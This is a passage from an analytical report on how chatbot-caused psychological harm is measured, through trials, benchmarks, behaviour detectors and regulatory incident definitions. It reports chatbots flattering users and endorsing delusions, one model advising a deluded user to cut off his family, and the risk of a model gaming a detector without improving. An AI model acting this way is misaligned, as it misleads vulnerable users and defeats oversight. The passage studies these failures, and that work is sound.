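This is a problem for any threshold based on beliefs that don't respond to evidence. Daniel's belief responded to all the evidence he received, but that evidence was bad. A fairer test would show him evidence from outside the conversation, such as a physics teacher's explanation of why the motor can't run, and check whether he gives it any weight. If he does, his false belief may not last long. If he explains it away, as he does in the version where he suspects tampering, the harm is more serious.

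### How an average near zero can hide severe harm

Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of a warm chatbot on emotional health. That is good news for most users, but it is compatible with serious harm to a few. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion for a month. For 990 of them, emotional health improves by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. The other ten get worse by two standard deviations, enough to take a person of average emotional health into the bottom 3 percent of the population. The average change is:

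(990 × 0.02 − 10 × 2) / 1,000 = −0.0002

A trial could correctly report no average effect even if one user in a hundred had suffered badly. Kirk and colleagues' results do not suggest that this happened, but their confidence interval is easily wide enough to allow for it.

Researchers can look for such people by comparing how many in each group got much worse. They need this comparison because a few people will get much worse whatever they do. If 5 percent would do so anyway and the chatbot raised this to 6 percent, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. None of the trials described here is nearly that large.

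Trials of this size are almost useless for detecting rarer harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have an 82 percent chance of including no victims. The same rate among 900 million users would mean 90,000 people seriously harmed. Researchers also have a duty to protect their participants, which makes serious harm less likely in a trial. When Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. They were right to do so, but the main trial then tested a safer chatbot than the original.

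Averages can hide benefits in the same way. An AI companion that helps one housebound man enormously but bores everyone else will look useless if judged by its average effect, and a developer who removed it for that reason would harm him.

### What satisfied users can tell us

Developers can observe satisfaction far more easily than harm because users rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up is evidence of safety only if harmed users give it less often than unharmed ones. But Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which a user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted or made judgments against their own values.

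This is probably because people in the last group often knew something had gone wrong. Someone who regrets a message to her ex-husband can blame the chatbot, but most people who had adopted a false belief still held it and were grateful. A register that relies on complaints will therefore include the embarrassing messages but miss many of the delusions.

These ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly address this because they assigned the replies at random. In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. Some participants called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

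Satisfaction also changes with time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They made people feel better just after a conversation but didn't improve their emotional health over the month. A rating at the end of a chat measures only the immediate effect. Asking the same person three months later would be more informative, especially if the question was whether she would make the same choice again.

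### May adults choose these relationships and beliefs?

One objection is that adults may live as they like, including by entering a monastery, marrying against their friends' advice or consulting an astrologer. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They note that adults sometimes willingly hand authority to someone else, and they consider deference a problem only if it leads to distorted beliefs or to judgments or actions that conflict with the person's own values. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose rules against chatbots that foster intimacy and dependence, but treat them as defaults "which an informed adult may override", for example by asking for role-play.

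The reply is strongest against banning companions. It is weaker as an argument that no harm occurred, because a climber who freely accepts the risk of falling is still injured if he breaks his leg, and we can count that injury without closing the mountain. With relationships, however, choice affects the harm itself, as it would if Walter had found his friends tedious. If he knows what he has lost, has tried a few weeks without the app and still prefers using it, he should not be counted as harmed.

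How a user came to want what he chose also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increased the desire for more AI companionship, so a user's wish to continue comes partly from the chatbot itself. That alone can't discredit the wish, since friendship and music also make people want more of them. The chatbot's influence matters more if he has tried to stop and failed, because he is then repeating a choice he has already rejected.

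A user's consent doesn't cover everyone their choice affects. When a chatbot's flattery keeps the user from apologizing to a friend, the friend has not consented to that flattery. Children also can't give informed consent as an adult can.

Whether a changed belief counts as epistemic harm depends heavily on what the user asked for. A man who tells a chatbot to play an adoring wife has chosen the adoration and knows where it comes from. But when a man asks whether he was wrong to shout at his son, he wants an honest opinion. If the chatbot flatters him, he has not chosen to be misled, however much he likes the answer.

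## Can developers count what the model does instead of what the user suffers?

A developer usually can't tell whether a user who enjoys its chatbot's flattery chose it freely or still sees their friends, but it can examine every reply its model wrote. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, the Microsoft study of risk behaviours, proposes counting certain kinds of reply instead of the user's injuries, so nobody has to diagnose the user or work out what caused an illness. The count is useful for preventing harm only if those replies are linked to people getting hurt.

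### Microsoft's eight behaviours

The researchers chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, that they could define narrowly, and that a reader could recognise in a single reply. Their guidelines also list exceptions, because several of the definitions would otherwise cover ordinary politeness.

| Behaviour | Example that counts | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | A stated wish to go on existing | A summary of the debate about machine minds |
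| Claiming human experience | Memories of a childhood or a sister | A story clearly presented as an illustration |
| Claiming a physical body | A claim to be sitting beside the user | A description of the hardware it runs on |
| Claiming emotions | A claim to miss the user | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | A plea to stay because the model would be lonely | An offer of help later |
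| Encouraging the replacement of people | A claim to be better company than friends | A remark that AI can complement other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | A promise always to back the user up | Support for one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Instructions for secretly tracking a partner | Advice about the user's own accounts |

Daniel's chatbot could pass this test. It called his motor historic and drafted letters to three ministries, and neither behaviour is on the list. The list includes promising to agree with him whatever the evidence, but not agreeing with him every time without such a promise. The researchers say the list is not exhaustive and that they chose the behaviours partly because these are easy to measure. A chatbot's claim to miss someone is easier to recognise than praise for bad physics. But a developer that used only this list would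 overlook the endorsement of delusions that psychiatrists describe in case reports.

### How the detector works

The researchers needed thousands of labelled replies to train a detector, and they used language models to produce nearly all of them. For each behaviour, software generated 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it. Several chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied to these. GPT-5.4 then judged almost every reply three times against the definition of each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. A DeepSeek model judged privacy violations instead, because GPT-5.4 did not reliably return a verdict on them. This produced about 374,000 labels on 47,062 replies. Only 2.7 percent of the labels were positive, partly because each message targeted just one of the eight behaviours.

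One person then labelled a sample of 2,959 cases and agreed with the language models on 92.4 percent of them. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. The detector did worst on claims of emotion, where people could reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is a courtesy or a claim to feel something.

The best version of the detector has two stages. A program turns each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model uses them to estimate the probability of each behaviour. The researchers set the cut-off low enough to catch at least 90 percent of the true cases in their development data. A language model then judges only the cases that pass, and the detector counts a behaviour only if both stages find it. On the test data, this cut calls to the language model by about 73 percent.

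On average across the eight behaviours, 86 percent of the cascade's detections matched the annotator's labels (its precision), and it found 76 percent of the behaviours the annotator had marked (its recall).

Its performance on ordinary conversations is less clear. The researchers also ran it on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. They report that the cascade flagged 1.5 percent of the replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4 percent. But the cascade counts only replies that its judge confirms, so it shouldn't flag nearly four times as many as the judge alone. At least one figure is probably wrong.

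The behaviours also cluster. In conversations with people who had experienced delusions, after a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply did so about seven times as often as the average reply. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring whole conversations, since a chatbot's single claim to be sad may mean nothing. Some clustering would appear anyway, because a chatbot has more occasions to claim feelings in a romantic conversation than in one about tax.

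### What other tests count as a failure

EUDAIMONIA tests for nine kinds of violation of the rules that Huang and colleagues propose against fostering intimacy and dependence. Some match Microsoft's behaviours, such as inventing a personal history. Others are milder, such as unsolicited praise and a "we" that implies the model is human. A model also violates the rules if it fails to disclose that it is an AI when the user seems to treat it as a real person. Daniel's chatbot would probably fail the test, because flattery and deference to questionable claims are both violations.

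Huang and colleagues took their material from WildChat but kept only messages likely to provoke violations. Their filters reduced 1.4 million English opening messages to 1,047 candidates, and 647 of the 969 messages in the final test are versions that language models rewrote to provoke more violations. The test checks a model only for violations that at least one of three older models committed in response to the same message. The resulting rates describe hard cases and would be far too high as estimates for ordinary conversations.

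Among models released in September 2026, Grok-4.7 failed 13.8 percent of the checks, GPT-6-Astra 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6 percent. Grok-3, released 19 months earlier than Grok-4.7, failed 67.3 percent. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1 percent of the checks on whether it revealed that it was an AI. Huang and colleagues state that a violation marks a behaviour that earlier research links to risk and does not show that anyone was harmed.

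*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the chats of 18 people who reported delusions and other psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers give a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and have it write the next reply. Each test uses the original transcript, so the new replies never change the course of the conversation. A language model scores each reply for one of 16 behaviours. Most are undesirable, such as endorsing a delusion, but two are desirable, namely discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence.

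The table gives the percentage of replies that showed two of the behaviours, in conversations the researchers had selected for each one.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original chats | 85.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
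| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 5.7 |

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original chats would overstate progress. Most of those replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers ran it again. They had selected conversations in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new attempt would look better, even one by the same model. The original product may also have used instructions or stored memories that the test leaves out. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the second run of GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a very large improvement.

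Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm. It might still do well on Microsoft's list, which leaves out failures to act, such as not discouraging self-harm.

GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of replies with the usual short history, and in 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Some of these replies may have been wrongly counted as failures, since not every message in such a conversation calls for discouragement and the automated judge agreed only moderately with human raters (κ of about 0.51). But neither problem obviously explains the increase.

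### Tests with invented users

Other researchers write the user's side of the conversation themselves. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced over 116 turns with GPT-5 that the world is a computer simulation. The team gave five models none, part or all of this conversation, followed by test messages, such as one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risk, such as adding new delusional ideas, and four kinds of safety, such as suggesting outside help.

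In December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o had average risk scores between 1.5 and 1.9, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored below 0.3. When Lee proposed cutting off his family for "the mission", with no earlier conversation, Grok gave him steps that included blocking their texts and changing his number.

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, but the two safer models intervened more as the history grew. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 intervened less as the history grew. Perhaps Lee was so clearly ill by the end that the extra history made his condition easier to recognise, while the extra messages in the real chats were more ambiguous. Lee is also only one invented man, and the raters scored only one reply to each test message.

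A later simulation, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), criticises this study for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The last criticism seems mistaken, because the chatbot in Lee's transcript takes the name Anima and claims to be developing consciousness.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier test of eight models that are now old. Each model went through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns. The models suggested professional or social support in about 37 percent of the turns where it was appropriate, and in 40 percent of the conversations they never suggested it. They did worse when the user only hinted at a delusion or a dangerous plan. A reply that neither confirmed nor challenged the delusion scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, so avoiding the subject counted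 as half a failure.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) warn that tests with simulated users could also be too optimistic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, they compared real and simulated conversations about practical tasks and found that simulated users tend not to introduce the communication problems that real people do. DelusionEval avoids this by using real messages, but people wrote those messages in reply to a different chatbot. Neither kind of test can show what Daniel would have typed if the first reply had corrected his physics.

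### Two models in opposite order

The choice of behaviours can decide which model looks safer. In EUDAIMONIA, Claude Opus 4.7 failed slightly fewer checks than GPT-5.4 on the real messages (31.9 against 32.1 percent) and clearly fewer on the rewritten ones (30.1 against 35.6 percent). In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 did much better. It endorsed fewer delusions and expressed friendly affection in 10.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 40.8 percent for Claude.

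Both results could be right, since the tests measure different behaviours in different conversations. But a hospital choosing between the two models couldn't tell from these scores which would harm fewer patients.

One rough way to validate a test is to see whether it gives a bad score to GPT-4o, the model most closely linked to reported delusions. DelusionEval gives GPT-4o a worse score than GPT-5.4. But on EUDAIMONIA's real messages, GPT-4o failed 34.8 percent of checks, slightly fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is a reason to doubt that EUDAIMONIA measures the risk of delusions, though it was designed mainly to detect unhealthy attachment. These comparisons are weak evidence in any case, since heavy use may partly explain why GPT-4o is linked to so many cases.

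### What does OpenAI's 0.07 percent count?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The estimate therefore implies about 560,000 people a week.

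OpenAI counted signs in users, not harms caused by ChatGPT, so its figure includes a man who types that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, whether ChatGPT agrees with him or persuades him to call a doctor. It misses a woman who keeps her delusion to herself, and also Daniel if the system classified his letters as ordinary engineering.

OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially as its methods improved, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer one. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At the old rate, that would be about 630,000 people, but nobody outside the company can check whether the rate has stayed the same. Nicholls and colleagues call the rate of severe potential for reality distortion in Claude comparable, but their figure is a share of conversations, not people.

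The October 2025 post also reports what the model did, which is closer to Microsoft's approach. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders rated 92 percent of the updated GPT-5's responses as compliant with the company's rules, up from 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 percent of ratings across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, so experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

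### Why most flags could be wrong

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, comparing its problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of users who really show signs of psychosis or mania. Its specificity is 99 percent, so it correctly leaves 99 percent of other users alone. These values are invented, because the post doesn't give the real ones. If 0.07 percent of users show signs, the results for 100,000 users would be:

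| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users who show signs | 70 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 63 | 63 |
| False flags | 999 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6% | 39% |

In general:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a register recorded every flagged user, 94 percent of its entries would be false positives with the first detector and 61 percent with the second. Specificity would have to be about 99.94 percent for half the flags to be correct.

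A second check can remove most of the false flags, which is one reason to use a cascade. If another detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity were run on the 1,062 users flagged by the first, it would keep about 57 of the correct flags and 10 of the false ones, so about 85 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both might mistake a novelist's draft for a delusion.

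A developer can estimate the total without knowing which flags are correct:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 1 percent for the first detector. That detector flags 1.062 percent of users, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.07 percent. But if the developer underestimated the false-positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, it would report 0.13 percent, nearly double the true rate. If it overestimated the false-positive rate by the same amount, it would report 0.014 percent, a fifth of the true rate.

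Rarity also lowers precision when developers count behaviours. The researchers measured the cascade's 86 percent precision on test data they had enriched with the eight behaviours, and it would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where they are rarer. Wrongly flagging a reply does less damage than wrongly flagging a person, though, because an engineer can read the reply and dismiss the flag. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* warns against using flags to judge individual users.

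### Near misses

In 1974 a United Airlines crew descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, nearly hit a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA flight descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for American pilots to report near misses.

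Microsoft's approach could do something similar for chatbots. A developer can find a bad reply on the day its model writes it, while a court may take years to decide whether the reply made anyone ill. The developer also has control over its model's replies but not over risk factors such as a user's family history. Because the detectors take only the model's replies as input, the company has less need to collect labels on users' private disclosures. Some of these replies are also wrong even if they hurt nobody, so a developer can record an alignment failure when, for example, its chatbot falsely claims to have a sister.

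The comparison with aviation is weaker when nobody knows what a behaviour leads to. An aircraft that keeps descending towards a mountain will hit it, so a near miss is a narrowly avoided disaster. A chatbot that claims to feel sad may not have come close to harming anyone. Encouraging a patient to skip his antipsychotics is much more like a near miss, because doctors know that people often relapse after stopping them.

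### When a stand-in measure misleads

Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to keep taking a drug or switch to a placebo. Results published in 1991 for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, showed that they more than doubled the death rate even though they had improved the surrogate. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

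Chatbot developers could make the same mistake. Claims of emotion may be common in harmful conversations because lonely or deluded users ask for them. If so, removing the claims might not prevent any illness. Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which the warmest model claimed feelings, suggests that such claims do little harm to most people, though it can't show they are safe for someone like Daniel.

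Removing a behaviour can also cause harm. A model that keeps reminding a suicidal man that it is only a program may drive him away before it can persuade him to ring a friend. And if a developer trains its model against the detector, the model may learn to avoid certain phrases without behaving any better. For example, it could improve its scores by no longer promising always to back Daniel up, but still agree with him every night and leave him no better off.

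These are reasons to test surrogates rather than abandon them. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials of different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes. No comparable evidence exists for Microsoft's eight behaviours. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* tests whether a detector can find the behaviours and leaves their link to injury to future work.

### Do the behaviours predict injury?

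A study could start with people who used a chatbot before their first psychotic episode. With consent, researchers would compare their chat logs with those of users who stayed well, matched for age, hours of use and topics discussed. Psychiatrists would diagnose the patients without seeing the logs, and the people labelling the chatbot's replies wouldn't know which users had fallen ill. If a chatbot behaviour appeared in the logs of 20 percent of patients and 10 percent of the others, a study with about 200 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial would need far more people, because researchers would have to wait for a rare illness to appear.

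The main difficulty is that users who are becoming ill provoke bad replies. Mehta and colleagues found that a delusional message has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot's replies. Researchers should therefore look at replies from before the first symptoms and compare replies to similar messages. If two people each ask whether a coincidence means something, and only the one whose chatbot agrees later falls ill, that is better evidence than a count of every delusional reply in a patient's log. Researchers would need many such pairs and would still miss some early symptoms.

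Only an experiment could show that removing a behaviour prevents harm. Randomising the release of a safer update could test whether chatbots cause psychosis. It could also test whether removing a behaviour prevents harm, if researchers measured the model's behaviours as well as the users' health. One release wouldn't be enough, because an update usually changes many things at once. After a dozen releases, researchers could check whether the updates that most reduced a behaviour also prevented the most illness. Psychotic episodes are rare, so measuring more common outcomes, such as a lost job or a broken friendship, might give an answer sooner.

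## What do regulators and incident registers require before they count a case?

A developer that counts its model's replies can write its own definitions. Regulators and public registers have written other definitions, some of which require developers to report, and the thresholds in them vary widely. Another version of Daniel's case will help compare them.

In this version, a psychiatrist diagnosed Daniel with bipolar disorder six years ago and he has taken lithium ever since. He talks to a general-purpose chatbot about his motor for four months, mostly at night, and it praises the design throughout. Then he becomes psychotic and spends three weeks in hospital. He never mentions suicide. His psychiatrist suspects that the conversations made the episode worse, but she can't rule out that it would have happened anyway.

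| Rule | Kind of harm | Severity | Causal link required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Health (including mental health), infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Any; "serious" for a serious incident | Direct or indirect | Whoever applies the definition |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Much the same list | Serious, for health | Direct or indirect, established or likely | The provider, then national authorities |
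| EU code of practice | Much the same list, with mental health named | Serious, for health | Reasonable suspicion | The developer, then the EU's AI Office |
| EU ban on manipulation | Physical, psychological, financial | Significant | Caused or reasonably likely | National authorities and courts |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Any | Alleged | The database's editors |
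| CSET framework | Tangible or intangible | Any | Direct | Trained annotators |
| California's SB 243 report | None; it counts crisis referrals | None | None | The operator |
| FTC unfairness test | Mainly money, health and safety | Substantial | Caused or likely | The FTC and courts |
| State deception laws | Usually none | The claim must matter to consumers | Usually none | State courts |

### The OECD's definitions

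The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, wanted governments to use the same terms for AI failures. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms in the table. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. A serious incident requires death or serious harm, and each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means.

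An ordinary incident has no severity threshold, so one night of anxiety caused by a chatbot could qualify. The definition of a serious incident also allows for small incidents that add up, which suits harms that build over months of conversation. An event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. It would also include the cases of the ten thousand people who dismissed the chatbot's praise for their motors.

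The definitions don't include a standard of proof. Someone who believes the chatbot contributed to Daniel's psychosis would record a serious incident, while a sceptic reading the same file might record a hazard or nothing. Governments can tolerate this inconsistency because the definitions are a shared vocabulary with no legal force of their own, but it would make national totals hard to compare.

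### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several listed harms, including serious harm to a person's health. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died.

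The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes severity in more detail than any of the other rules. It borrows from the EU's medical device rules and counts either a condition that requires hospitalisation or a psychological disease serious enough to impair significant life activities, such as day-to-day functioning. Daniel meets both tests. A man who couldn't work for eight months but never saw a doctor might meet the second, though he would need to show that he had a disease.

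The draft's test for causation is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without the incident. The phrase "in its concrete form" matters for people who were already ill. As in a lawsuit, Daniel's case could count even if he would have had an episode anyway, provided the flattery prolonged it. The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but Daniel used the chatbot in a way any developer could foresee.

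The draft is less helpful in defining an incident, which it describes as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A companion app designed to flatter users does not deviate when it flatters them. Regulators could argue that a resulting psychosis was unplanned, but read literally, the definition fits a model that fails by accident better than one that causes harm while working as designed.

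Article 73 does not cover Daniel's chatbot, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. High-risk systems are mostly those used in sensitive settings such as hiring and credit scoring. A chatbot that is legally a medical device would be high-risk, but according to the draft, Article 73 would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law already covers injuries to patients.

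The duty also applies to almost nothing yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and the new date for the sensitive uses listed in an annex is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Commission took comments on its guidance until November 2025 and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

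### Mental health in the code of practice

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

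Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its Measure 9.3 covers serious harm to a person's health "(mental and/or physical)". If a developer establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model directly or indirectly led to such harm, it must report the harm within 15 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. This threshold is much lower than a court's, and Daniel's case would probably meet it.

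The low standard makes sense because the first report is only a starting point. It must identify the harm, the people affected and the chain of events as far as the developer knows them. An analysis of what the model did and why can follow. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a developer's lawyers may still worry about how a report would look in an American court.

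The larger problem is that the developer may not find out what happened to Daniel. His hospital has no duty to tell the developer, and his log doesn't show what happened after he stopped typing. Under the code, developers should search police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report incidents. The 15 days may still never begin if Daniel's sister doesn't write to the company or talk to a journalist.

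The number of reports would also be a poor measure of how many people were affected. A developer may add similar incidents to its report on the first one, so one report could cover fifty hospital admissions. The reports go to the authorities, and this part of the code doesn't require developers to publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has reported a case of psychosis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, but the one incident it names is a hack by rogue AI agents.

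The code gives public mental health as one example of a risk that developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. But the risks that every signatory must assess are chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that flatters users individually doesn't easily fit that definition, even if it flatters a million of them.

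### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act has also banned some practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

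The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these terms. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that significant harm can be psychological, and that whether harm is significant depends on context, including its severity and cumulative effects. One example in the guidelines, quoted in ICT&amp;health's *First EU AI Act guidelines*, is a care robot that pushes vulnerable older people into activities against their will and so worsens their mental health. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists chatbots that promote self-harm to users, an example closer to the lawsuits against OpenAI.

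Because likely harm is enough, a regulator could act before anyone fell ill. The other conditions are harder to meet. Daniel's chatbot learned to flatter because people rewarded flattery in training, and nobody has settled whether that makes it "purposefully manipulative". The article covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their objective. A regulator would also need to identify a decision, such as abandoning his job, and show that flattery had impaired his ability to make it.

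Daniel's diagnosis could help a regulator here, because bipolar disorder can be a disability and Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban also has significant harm as a condition. In a lawsuit, the company could cite the same diagnosis as an alternative explanation for his illness.

Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Because the fines can be so large, a regulator will probably want much more evidence than the Act's wording requires.

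### Registers built from the news

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm only has to be alleged, and it could be as minor as a headache or as serious as a suicide. Anyone can submit a case, but a new incident normally needs a published report, which editors check before they accept it. Later events that are very similar can be added as "variants" of the first without their own published reports.

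Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a stricter framework, which its annotators have applied to the database. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published it in 2023. It requires a harmed person or thing, a harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. In this framework, tangible harm is observable and verifiable, such as a broken leg or lost savings. Intangible harm can't be observed directly or has no material effect, as with many violations of privacy.

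Psychosis can count as both tangible and intangible harm. Nobody can see a delusion, but a three-week hospital admission and a dismissal letter are easy to verify. An annotator who starts with those events can record tangible harm, and other annotators will probably agree, as the clinicians who rated the Human Line Project's accounts mostly did about hospital admissions. But a register that recorded only tangible harm would omit the harm to Walter's friendships and any epistemic harm that hadn't yet damaged someone's finances or health.

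The OECD's incident monitor also draws on the news, using software to find and sort the articles. Both registers therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover. Journalists report deaths and lawsuits, but rarely social withdrawal. Lawsuits are easier to report because the complaint provides names, dates and quotations from the chat log. Famous products get more coverage than obscure companion apps, and stories in English are easier to find.

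Invented figures can illustrate how much news coverage can distort a register's count. Suppose chatbots contribute in one year to ten suicides, 2,000 psychiatric admissions and 50,000 lost friendships. Newspapers cover half the suicides, one admission in a thousand and none of the lost friendships. A register based on that coverage will contain five suicides and two admissions, so suicide will look more common than admission when it is 200 times rarer.

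Trends are unreliable for the same reason. A single well-publicised lawsuit can lead other families to come forward and editors to assign more stories, so entries may rise while the products get safer. Entries may also fall when people lose interest in the subject. One newspaper story can enter several counts, because a developer that follows the EU's code searches the same news and databases. Three records of Daniel's case could look like independent confirmation when all three depend on one interview with his sister.

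Still, these registers record incidents that official systems don't track. A single well-documented story is enough to alert a developer to a new kind of failure. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable incident reporting. Until that changes, journalists will do much of the documenting of incidents.

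### California counts referrals

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, the law as signed requires each operator to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of referral notices it issued in the previous calendar year and describes its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts.

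An operator doesn't have to show or even suspect that its chatbot harmed anyone, and it doesn't have to report what happened after a referral. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those times had produced a notice, the report would include more than 100 notices but wouldn't record his death. Because reports aren't allowed to identify users, the office couldn't tell that all the notices went to one boy.

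A high number is also ambiguous, because the product may attract or create despair, or its detector may simply work well. A company could halve its figure by making the detector less sensitive. The law tries to limit this by requiring evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Although the count doesn't measure the number of harms, it may still help the state plan crisis services.

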